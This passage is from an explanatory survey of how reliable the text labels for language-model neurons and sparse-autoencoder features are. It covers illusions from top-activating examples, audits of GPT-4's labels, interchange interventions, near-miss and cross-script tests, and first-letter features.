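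Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 different neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. Several neurons had top sentences full of nested quotation marks, which mark song titles in the Quora data. This may be part of the reason Neuron 221 looked like a song detector. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most outlying 1% or 10% of sentences.

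The last cause is the annotators themselves. The six of them found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set on average, and the researchers suspect that some of these patterns came from an "overactive" imagination.

These results cover whole sentences in the last layer of one older model, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. SAE features may be less prone to the illusion because researchers train them to separate concepts, but the experiment tested only neurons, so it can't show by how much.

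### Checking a label against its own examples

Given neuron 221's top Quora sentences, an explainer might well write the label "questions about the meaning of songs". A reader who then compares the label with the same sentences on the dashboard will find that it fits them all. This check is circular because the explainer wrote the label to fit those sentences, so it would fit them whether or not the neuron has anything to do with songs in other text.

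Bayes' rule shows how little the reader has learned:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{fits})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{fits})}=\frac{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

Here a label is "good" if it describes the unit in general, and it "fits" if it matches the top examples. If a good label fits its examples 99% of the time and a bad one 95% of the time, a reader who starts out 50% sure that the label is good should be about 51% sure after finding that it fits, but only about 17% sure after finding that it doesn't. Checking the label against the top examples can therefore catch a careless explainer, but a fit is almost no evidence that the label describes the unit in general.

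Putting the pattern into words makes the problem worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that neuron 221's Quora sentences shared a very specific structure as well as a topic, so either could have been the pattern. Someone who sees only the label "songs", and not the sentences, wouldn't know that the structure was a possibility.

Reading the examples before the label, as in the evidence-first workflow, doesn't solve this. The reader would probably also think of songs, then see the label and take it as independent confirmation, although both are based on the same ten sentences. Scoring the label on new texts from the same dataset has a similar weakness, because a dataset-level pattern would appear in those texts too.

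Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. It also matters that each dataset keeps its own list of top activations. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten from one dataset were stronger than any of the ten from the other, so a combined top ten would come from only one dataset and omit the other's pattern.

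*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two sanity checks for methods of scoring labels, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. Both alter the record of which inputs contain the concept, which should make a sound score worse. Many common scores did not change at all, even after massive changes to the record. Recall fails the Extra Labels Test, which adds false entries, because broadening a concept never lowers the share of activating inputs it covers. The label "text", for example, would have perfect recall for every neuron in a language model. Scores computed on a mix of top-activating and random inputs, as OpenAI's first neuron scores were, also fail.

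### Judging labels across the whole range

One way to avoid this circularity is to have people judge whether the concept is present in inputs of every activation strength, without knowing how strongly the unit responded. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for image models. Crowd workers saw a label and 15 images and selected the images that contained the concept. The label's score was the correlation between those judgments and the neuron's activations.

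Doing this for all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost about $600 per label, and a small random sample doesn't work because most concepts are rare. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random sample of 180 would miss all of them about 83% of the time. The researchers therefore choose images with a probability close to

$$q(x_i)\propto|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $\bar c_i$ is whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and the same spread. This favours the images that affect the correlation most. Since nobody knows $\bar c_i$ in advance, a cheap image-and-text model called SigLIP estimates it. The researchers spread a fifth of the probability evenly over all images so that none is out of reach, and then weight the results to undo the uneven sampling. This method needs about 13 times fewer images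 for the same accuracy.

Crowd workers also make mistakes, about 23% of the time in this study, so false sightings of a rare concept can outnumber real ones. The researchers therefore calculated how likely the concept was to be present given all the ratings. If the probability is 5% before any ratings and two of three workers see the concept, a majority vote would count it as present, but the calculation gives only 15%. Even when all three see it, the probability is 66%. Using this calculation cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods cut the cost of evaluating 1,000 labels by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160.

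All five labelling methods did badly on the 100 neurons tested in each of two image models. Even the best, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2, so a typical label from it accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in a neuron's activation. It was also the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is because the two methods base their labels on the strongest activations, which makes the labels too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more.

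The labels are not the only cause of this, since some neurons may have no short description. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation* suggests that labels written by language models might do better on SAE features.

### Extending a pattern to new images

Researchers can also test top examples without labels, by checking whether people can use the examples to predict what else activates a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for three such experiments with two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine for contrast, then chose which of two new images matched the first group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

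Half of the experiment used neurons, and the other half used dictionary elements, which resemble SAE features but come from an older technique called non-negative matrix factorisation.

| Model | Contrast images | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Lowest activations | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar subjects, low activations | 76.2% | 85.1% |
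| VGG16 | Similar subjects, low activations | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary elements were easier to read every time. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed, the middle row means they recognised it for about 52% of neurons and 70% of dictionary elements. This supports dictionaries, but it doesn't test for the BERT illusion, because all the images came from one collection, ImageNet, and the correct answer was another strongly activating image. Someone who had learned "songs" from neuron 221's Quora sentences would pass an equivalent test that used more Quora sentences.

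People can also pass without understanding the unit. If the contrast images all show monkeys, they can just notice that one of the new images shows a monkey and pick the other. Colin and colleagues added contrast images with similar subjects to prevent this, but say that it worked only partly.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, showed more clearly how large this problem is. It repeated the original kind of test but replaced the top images with images from the middle of the activation ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these baselines.

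The follow-up dropped the two-way choice and used SAE features from six image models. Participants saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it fired. Some clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to fire, and others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed responses from 377 people.

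People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. Of the six models, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68, but their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. Average ratings for all six models lay between 3.38 and 3.68, so people felt about equally sure whether or not they could predict where a feature would fire.

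## An audit of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL

Readers who cannot trust their own sense that they understand a unit may rely on the label's score instead. Huang and colleagues were the first to test rigorously whether this is safe, using the labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that even the highest-scoring labels were often wrong. GPT-2 XL was released in 2019 and has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the error rates may not hold for recent models, but the faults the audit found in the scoring method are not specific to GPT-2 XL.

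### Two sets of sentences

About 1,700 of the model's 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random. They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron's activation would be above zero on every text that fits the label and on no other text. They built one set of sentences to look for texts that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, and another to look for texts that activate the neuron but don't fit the label.

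To find texts that fit a label but don't activate the neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and write a sentence around each one. To find texts that activate the neuron but don't fit its label, they searched a large corpus for words that activate it and asked GPT-3.5 whether those words fit the label. In a sample prompt for the label "color-related words", GPT-3.5 picked out only five colours from a list of 20 words that also included "north", "narrow" and "grandchildren". The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. They used a simple program instead of GPT-3.5 for labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it processes tokens, not letters.

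On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the sentences that fit their labels (precision). The labels fit only 50% of the sentences on which the neurons fired (recall), even though they were from the top 0.6% of labels. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. It was 0.00 when the researchers paired labels with random neurons, so the labels do contain information about their neurons.

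All 300 labels had official scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range the score did not help to tell better labels from worse ones. Its correlation with F1 was -0.1. Someone choosing among the top labels therefore gains nothing by preferring one scored 0.95 to one scored 0.82. The score might still help to tell a good label from a terrible one, since correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range.

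### What the neurons did instead

One neuron is labeled "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, as expected from the label. But it did not fire on a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved for", and it did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues examined a neuron with this label more closely and found that it also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". The days it missed did not follow "on". So the neuron seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days of the week share with websites, although the Wednesday sentence shows that "on" isn't always necessary.

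Another label was "proper names, specifically names related to mathematicians, scientists, and artists". The neuron fired in a sentence about Einstein's theory of relativity but not in one about Stephen Hawking. It also fired in a sentence about what a software engineer needs to compose, which contains no name.

The most misleading label is "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested the neuron with pairs of sentences that differed mainly in one adjective, such as a pandemic with a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron responded about equally to both, so it seems to respond to descriptions of a change's size, whether small or large. Suppose this neuron was active when a model gave bad advice about a serious side effect. An investigator who knew only the label could conclude that the model had represented the side effect as minor, but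 the neuron would be just as likely to be active if the model had represented it as serious.

Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels whose neurons fired on text the label didn't cover. In at least six cases, the neuron responded to the opposite of the labelled concept, such as "above" for a label about "below". Most of the other neurons responded to words that were unrelated to the label but related to one another, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons whose labels cover only one of their meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, a neuron that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning. When the PRISM researchers grouped its activating texts by topic, they got separate labels for quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an".

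Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 compared with 0.62), probably because there is less room for argument about what they cover. Many of the others are vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might mean Italian dishes, pizza toppings or both. It is also unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. A reader can easily choose whichever meaning fits the text at hand, and so keep finding that a vague label is confirmed.

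### How a half-wrong label earns a perfect score

Huang and colleagues use the invented neuron described earlier to explain how these labels could have scored so well. The neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". In the audit, half of the sentences built to fit the label would contain "2001", so its precision would be 0.50. The official score would still be perfect unless "2001" happened to appear in one of the five random excerpts.

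The official test would catch the mistake half of the time only if "2001" appeared in about 13% of all excerpts. If it appears in one in a thousand, the test would need about 3,000 random excerpts instead of five to have a 95% chance of including one. This argument leaves out top excerpts that mention both years, which would also expose the mistake. Such excerpts could be fairly common with dates, but they would be rare for concepts that seldom appear together.

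The Extra Labels Test from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* confirms the problem on real neurons. Adding as many false entries as there were true ones lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons on a uniform sample of inputs, but for only 60% when half the sample was top-activating inputs. The researchers give this as the reason labels with very high official scores did so poorly in the audit.

Gao and colleagues likewise wrote in 2024 that labels for SAE features tend to be too broad, which gives them good recall but poor precision. Gao had already noticed this while working on OpenAI's original labels, and had found the "don't stop" neuron mentioned earlier. While a label that leaves out a meaning, such as "minor changes", can lead readers to infer too much from a neuron firing, a broad label can lead them to infer too much from it not firing. Someone who believes that the "don't stop"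 neuron fires on every "stop" might see that it didn't fire on an instruction to stop and conclude that the model had failed to detect the instruction.

In the audit, recall was lower than precision, which doesn't quite fit this picture. This is probably because the two groups measured different activations. A label gets a higher OpenAI score for covering the strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero. A label can therefore be too broad to describe the strongest activations and still miss half of what the neuron responds to.

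Measuring precision takes a lot of compute when a model as large as GPT-4 has to predict the activations. Gao and colleagues therefore tried replacing English labels with token patterns that a program can check, using a modified version of the Neuron to Graph method. The program starts with up to 16 texts on which a feature fires and trims each one to the shortest ending that keeps at least half of the activation. It then tests which remaining tokens a wildcard can replace. One resulting pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had 0.06 and 0.05. These patterns are unambiguous, which is why Huang and colleagues also favour formal languages over English for explanations. But they can express only simple regularities, and a short list of token sequences can't capture a concept such as "concealment".

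### Encoded and used

A label can describe perfectly when a neuron fires without explaining what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, help it count sentences, or do nothing that matters for the output. A neuron encodes a concept if its activation shows whether the concept is present, and the model uses that information if it relies on the activation to produce its output. Someone explaining a model's mistake needs to know whether the model used what the neuron encodes, because a neuron can fire on the text where the mistake occurred without having contributed to it.

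Huang and colleagues take this distinction from *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021). Antverg and Belinkov used three methods to rank the neurons of a multilingual version of BERT by how much information each carries about grammatical properties such as number and tense. They then altered the top-ranked neurons and measured how the model's predictions changed. The simplest method, which compares a neuron's average activation on, say, singular and plural words, was the best at finding neurons that the model uses, but not at finding neurons that predict the property. The two groups of neurons overlapped but were not the same.

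To test for use, Huang and colleagues swapped activations between two runs of the model, a technique called an interchange intervention. They explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y is a year and the model reliably answers with the next one. For a neuron labelled "years", the test has four steps:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", to which it would normally answer 2024.
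3. During this second run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. Read the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change to 2001.

In symbols, if $s$ is the prompt with 2000, $b$ is the prompt with 2023 and $z$ is the activation of neuron $a$ on $s$, the test is whether

$$\tau\big(M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)\big)=\tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

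where $M_{a\leftarrow z}(b)$ is the model's run on $b$ with the neuron set to $z$, and $\tau$ picks out the answer. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task, though it could matter for another.

The year prompt is an illustration. The experiment itself covered six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together account for 27% of OpenAI's labels. Each concept had two tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming the capital of a country, and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. Because a single neuron was unlikely to have much effect, the researchers swapped groups of neurons, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They selected each group in one of three ways: by how strongly the GPT-4 labels pointed to the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test prompts,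 or at random.

Swapping neurons selected by label changed the answers about as often as swapping random ones did. Numbers were the only exception, and even there selecting neurons by label worked far worse than selecting them by activation. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that followed a concept most closely produced 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. In the middle and later layers, swapping had an effect only when the researchers swapped several layers together. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

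This last result isn't evidence against the labels in particular, since a concept may be spread over so many neurons that no single one is decisive, however well it is described. The comparison between the three ways of selecting neurons is stronger evidence against them, because it shows that some groups of neurons had an effect and that the labels didn't identify them. Selection by activation had an advantage, because it used the same prompts as the test. But random selection had no such advantage, and selection by label was hardly any better, so the labels were little help in deciding which neurons to edit.

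### Do weak activations matter?

The audit arguably held the labels to a standard they were never meant to meet. OpenAI claimed only that a label scoring 0.8 or more accounts for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and warned that even high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A label that describes the strong activations well could therefore have low recall because it misses weak ones that hardly affect the model.

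This reply could explain the low recall but not the low precision. The audit counted even the faintest activity as firing, so a stricter definition could only reduce the labels' precision on those sentences or leave it unchanged.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, offer some support for the reply in the case of SAE features. They had one Claude model rate how well texts matched the labels of four features from another Claude model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its label well, and texts that activated it weakly matched less well. Weak activations also contribute less to the SAE's output, because the SAE adds each feature's direction in proportion to its activation. However, the researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, and the ratings covered only texts on which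 a feature fires, which tests recall but not precision.

For ordinary neurons, weaker activations can have a large combined effect because there are so many of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each neuron of an image classifier in turn and measured how its predictions changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, although each had on average nearly eight times the effect of a typical image. The top 10% of images accounted for only 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label about skiing would not help someone investigating a misclassified dog. SAE features don't activate on most inputs, so their weak activations may matter less than those of ordinary neurons.

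*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* measures how often a neuron responds more strongly to a text written to fit its label than to an ordinary text, which avoids having to decide where firing begins. A useless label would score about 0.5. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons averaged 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.73. PRISM writes five labels for each neuron, and the best of the five averaged 0.85, but picking the best of five afterwards raises the score of any method. Even with labels taken from other neurons, the best of five averaged 0.65. The average PRISM label also scored 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's, so writing several labels can cover more of what a neuron does but doesn't make each label more reliable.

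### Constructed sentences and single neurons

The audit's precision and recall are not estimates for ordinary text, because the audit gave equal weight to each of the 20 words that GPT-3.5 listed for a label. A neuron that fires on "blue" but not on "magenta" was penalized as much as one with the opposite pattern, even though "blue" is far more common. Precision on ordinary text could be higher if neurons mostly miss rare words, or lower if GPT-3.5 tended to list the most typical examples. Recall, as the paper calculates it, also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains. These problems cast doubt on the exact figures, but they would not explain why a neuron responds equally to "negligible" and "drastic".

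Huang and colleagues also question whether single neurons are worth labelling. They trained a weighted sum of several neurons' activations to predict whether a text fits a label. They compared predictions from the neurons whose labels were closest to the one being tested with predictions from randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons combined | F1, similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
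| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the labels made little difference. Much of the information about a concept seems to be spread across the layer, so a neuron labelled "colours" is one of many whose activity depends on colours, not the single place where the model stores information about them.

Neurons may still be useful in groups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits, sets of units that together produce a behaviour, and finds that circuits made of neurons can perform as well as equally small ones made of SAE features. Its method selects neurons by their effect on the output and uses written labels only as a supplement, so an investigator knows that a neuron took part in the behaviour before reading its label.

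## Sparse-autoencoder labels tested on near misses, rewordings and a second script

Researchers built SAEs to find features that each have one meaning, because neurons can mix several, and this largely worked. Paulo and colleagues found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons. But a feature can seem to have a single meaning on its dashboard and still have a misleading label. Later tests have checked whether SAE labels have the low precision and recall that the GPT-2 XL audit found in neuron labels.

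### Texts that almost fit

Random counterexamples are a weak test of a label because most are about something else. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead used close negatives, which resemble sentences that activate the feature but do not activate it themselves.

Suppose a test of the label "stop" for the "don't stop" neuron uses 100 texts that activate the neuron and 100 random ones. The label will score close to 100%. If you replace the random texts with 100 sentences about bus stops and stopping for lunch, the scorer will predict that the neuron fires on all of them, and the score will drop to 50%, no better than guessing.

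Ma and colleagues report that close negatives are better at proving labels wrong and expose biases in existing methods. They say automatic labels are often too broad and often don't account for the possibility that a feature has several meanings.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia of the first fault. One feature was labelled as firing on web development instructions, but it did not fire on texts that a language model wrote to fit that label, and it fired strongly on texts about the programming language Dart. Another, labelled "third-person singular verbs", turned out to fire on the word "Hates" in film titles. The developers of a rival labelling method picked these examples to show its strengths, so the examples don't show how common the fault is.

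More abstract labels need the same kind of test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* concludes that features that seem to represent reasoning may instead follow simpler cues that tend to accompany it. A text with the cues but no reasoning could separate the two explanations, whereas a top-activating example full of careful reasoning can't, because it will also be full of those cues.

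Close negatives can make a good label score badly, though. When a feature doesn't fire on a text that seems to fit the label, the fault may be in the feature. For example, the feature for words beginning with S doesn't fire on "short", so a sensible label would lose points. To find out how often features have gaps like this, researchers need a test that doesn't use labels.

### New texts like the old ones

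Tian and colleagues designed such a test. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, ten from the top of its activation range and five from a wider sample. They showed these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. The result approximates the precision of an ideal label, one exact enough to produce only texts like the examples.

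The researchers looked most closely at an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and dropped those that fired too rarely to supply 15 excerpts, as well as those that often stopped firing once an excerpt was cut to about 20 tokens. The remaining 2,061 features may therefore be simpler than average.

Most of them did well. But among the 1,347 features that an automatic test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Some of the 82 probably scored low by chance, because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 70% of suitable texts would still fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 23, since even a feature that fires on half of suitable texts would fire on two or fewer out of ten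 only about 5% of the time.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples, Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's known examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated every text written for an unrelated feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't approving everything.

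This is a problem for the evidence-first workflow, because the people in this check saw examples without a label and still could not tell a text that activates the feature from one that doesn't. For features like these, even a reader who studies the examples carefully, with no label to anchor on, will expect the feature to fire where it won't.

Tian and colleagues also report that, in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt included the automatic label. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general. They give no figures, and the reader was a language model, but anchoring would produce the same pattern, with the same examples leading to worse predictions when a label accompanied them.

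The average feature fired on fewer of its new texts as SAEs grew from 65,000 features to a million, and the same decline appeared across seven SAE designs. One likely reason is that larger SAEs have more specialised features, like the one for "short", which fire in place of general ones on some texts.

### One language, two scripts

A label such as "diseases and conditions" doesn't specify a language, so a reader will assume that the feature fires on diseases in any language the model understands. Karne tested this assumption with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A simple program can convert text from one alphabet to the other and back without losing anything.

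This makes it possible to find out what causes a failure. If a feature fires on an English sentence but not on its Serbian translation, the reason could be the language, the word order, a shade of meaning lost in translation, or the alphabet. If it fires on a Serbian sentence in Latin letters but not on the same sentence in Cyrillic, only the characters and the tokens the model divides them into have changed, while the words, grammar and meaning are the same. Earlier work compared scripts by putting other languages into Latin letters, but models rarely process such text, so it was unnatural as well as in a different script. Serbian avoids this problem because both its scripts are in everyday use.

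Karne ran 300 sentences from news, children's reference and travel texts through Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs at four of its 62 layers. Karne tested a feature on a sentence only if it fired on both the English original and a reworded Russian version, which differs in script, language and wording. The feature's Neuronpedia label also had to describe content rather than, say, punctuation. Karne then checked whether the feature fired on other versions of the sentence and counted a miss each time it did not. The miss rate is therefore 1 minus the label's precision on that kind of text.

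| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, the alphabet made no clear difference. At layer 53, features missed sentences in Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as those in Serbian Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The gap between languages was larger, with layer 53 features missing about 7% of reworded English sentences and 30% of Serbian ones, averaged across the two scripts.

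The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable than the one between English and Serbian. Karne selected features partly because they fired on the English originals, which favors reworded English, so the measured gap between English and Serbian is an upper limit. Neither Serbian script had such an advantage over the other. Karne also measured only at the last token of each sentence, which affects the absolute miss rates. A feature for athletes could fire on an athlete's name but not on the last token, and this would count as a miss.

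The miss rates probably differ because the model's training data contained different amounts of each kind of text. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in recent collections, Russian 6–7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%, of which perhaps a third is in Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, though Karne presents this only as a correlation across four kinds of text.

A reader could not tell any of this from the label. A layer-40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The label is accurate but incomplete, and Karne's manual check of a sample of such features found that their labels mostly fit their top-activating examples. Comparing the label with the dashboard would therefore reveal no error. A reader can find the gap only by trying a text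 that keeps the meaning and changes the form, which a monolingual reader has no reason to do.

Neuronpedia's labels from Claude Sonnet and from the cheaper Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts at every layer, which suggests that the problem is in the features rather than the labeller. Karne proposes drawing the explainer's examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Either change might make a label more accurate without making the feature itself more consistent.

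These results don't show that SAE features are superficial. Karne also measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The overlap between an English sentence and a reworded Russian version averaged 0.39 across the layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. For the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, it was 0.73. When one feature misses a sentence, a more general one may also fire instead. So an investigator who finds that a "deception" feature doesn't fire on a Serbian text can't conclude that the model failed to register the deception.

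### Coffee, coffins and first letters

The tests so far looked for features that stay silent when they should fire. The title of Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describes the opposite error, in which a feature fires where its label doesn't fit. "Coffee" and "coffins" share only their first four letters, so a feature that fires on both may respond partly to spelling. Someone who read only the label "coffee" would think that a model processing a text about a funeral was representing coffee.

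Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known SAE results on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. They could extract features and steer with them in basic cases, but the effects of steering depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and thematically similar features were hard to tell apart. They point out that researchers rely on steering to confirm automatic labels. For example, if turning up a "coffee" feature makes the model talk about coffee, the label seems right. This check is weak if its result changes with the layer, strength or context.

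In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) went beyond a single odd feature and measured how often SAE features match a clearly defined concept, the first letter of a word. They used 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and nearly 169,000 tokens made up of English letters. In each SAE, they looked for the most specific feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter, which gave 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter. They counted a match if at least 70% of the tokens the feature fires on also begin with that letter.

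Only 5% of the pairs matched even by this loose standard, and no feature matched its letter exactly. In 55% of the pairs, the feature covered its letter well but also fired on many other tokens. In most of the rest, it covered a second letter too.

Zhang and colleagues treat the feature as the classifier, so their recall is what we call precision here. Its median in the 55% group was 0.97, meaning that the feature fires on nearly all tokens that begin with the letter. But the feature fires on 2.7 times as many tokens as begin with the letter, so only about 0.97/2.7, or 36%, of the tokens it fires on begin with that letter. In our terms, this is the recall of a label such as "begins with b".

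$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{0.97\,n}{2.7\,n} \approx 0.36$$

The figure is rough because it combines two typical values and counts every token once, regardless of how common the token is. Still, a reader who saw such a feature fire and inferred that the word begins with B would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time.

The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start, especially in second place. The feature for B also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", which are names from computer code. The tokens that the features miss are mostly foreign, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". This fits Karne's finding that features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most.

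The share of matches was again 5% when the researchers instead picked the feature with the best F1 score for each letter. The mismatch therefore probably didn't come from their original selection rule, which demanded broad coverage and so could favour broad features. A simple linear classifier using the same layer as the SAEs identified the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the model does represent first letters, but the SAEs divide that information up in some other way.

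The usual scoring methods can miss this kind of mismatch. A rule that a language model wrote for the B feature reached an F1 of 0.93 on a selected sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The selected sample, like the balanced samples used for detection, barely penalised a rule for being too broad. Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring labels on the whole vocabulary.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, add that a random sample can miss a rare second meaning, as OpenAI's five random excerpts could. They also surveyed hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activity were harder to interpret than the rest. Anyone who begins by listing the most active features, to avoid searching by label, is therefore likely to see a disproportionate number of features that are hard to interpret.

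### More careful labels, and labels with several meanings

Crude labelling may explain some of the failures in tests that start from a label. Most automatic labels come from a single reading of a few dozen excerpts, and a better method could have found the Dart language or the film titles, as SAEExplainer did. Crude labelling is a weaker explanation for the results of Tian and colleagues, who used no labels, and of Karne, who got the same pattern from two labellers.

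Longer or more precise wording doesn't always help either. For the letter features that fired too widely, Zhang and colleagues tried "starts with the letter", "contains the letter", two versions of "has the letter near the start", and a rule written by a language model. All five had a median F1 between 0.55 and 0.65 when measured against the whole vocabulary. These features may be impossible to describe in a phrase of ordinary length.

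Some researchers have responded by allowing a feature more than one meaning. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many SAE features respond to several patterns, while Neuronpedia gives only one explanation for each feature. They also report that different language models often explain the same feature differently. Their AI agent instead proposes several explanations, writes texts to test them, and revises them according to whether the feature fires. PRISM also produces several descriptions of each unit, though this did not make the individual descriptions more reliable. Ma and colleagues break each label into components and refine it through a branching series of revisions, which they say improves quality.

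A label with several parts has an advantage for readers prone to anchoring, because it gives them an alternative from the start. Adding items to the label can raise recall, and a long enough list will fit any text on the screen, but each item is also a new prediction about when the feature fires, and a wrong one lowers precision.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out mixed features. It instructs a language model to judge whether a feature has a single meaning, to accept a comma-separated label only if the items describe one property, and to be wary of broad lists. This is a reasonable way to find features with a single meaning, but a method evaluated only on those would seem to work better than it does on the features investigators actually encounter.

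Training a model to write labels has brought small gains so far. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features, giving it each feature's direction as input instead of a set of excerpts. Its labels reached a simulation score of about 0.45, while Neuronpedia's labels for the same features scored 0.43. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in activation. Because the model learned from Neuronpedia's labels, it may have picked up their weaknesses, so its score doesn't show how good a label could be.

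### When experts wrote the labels

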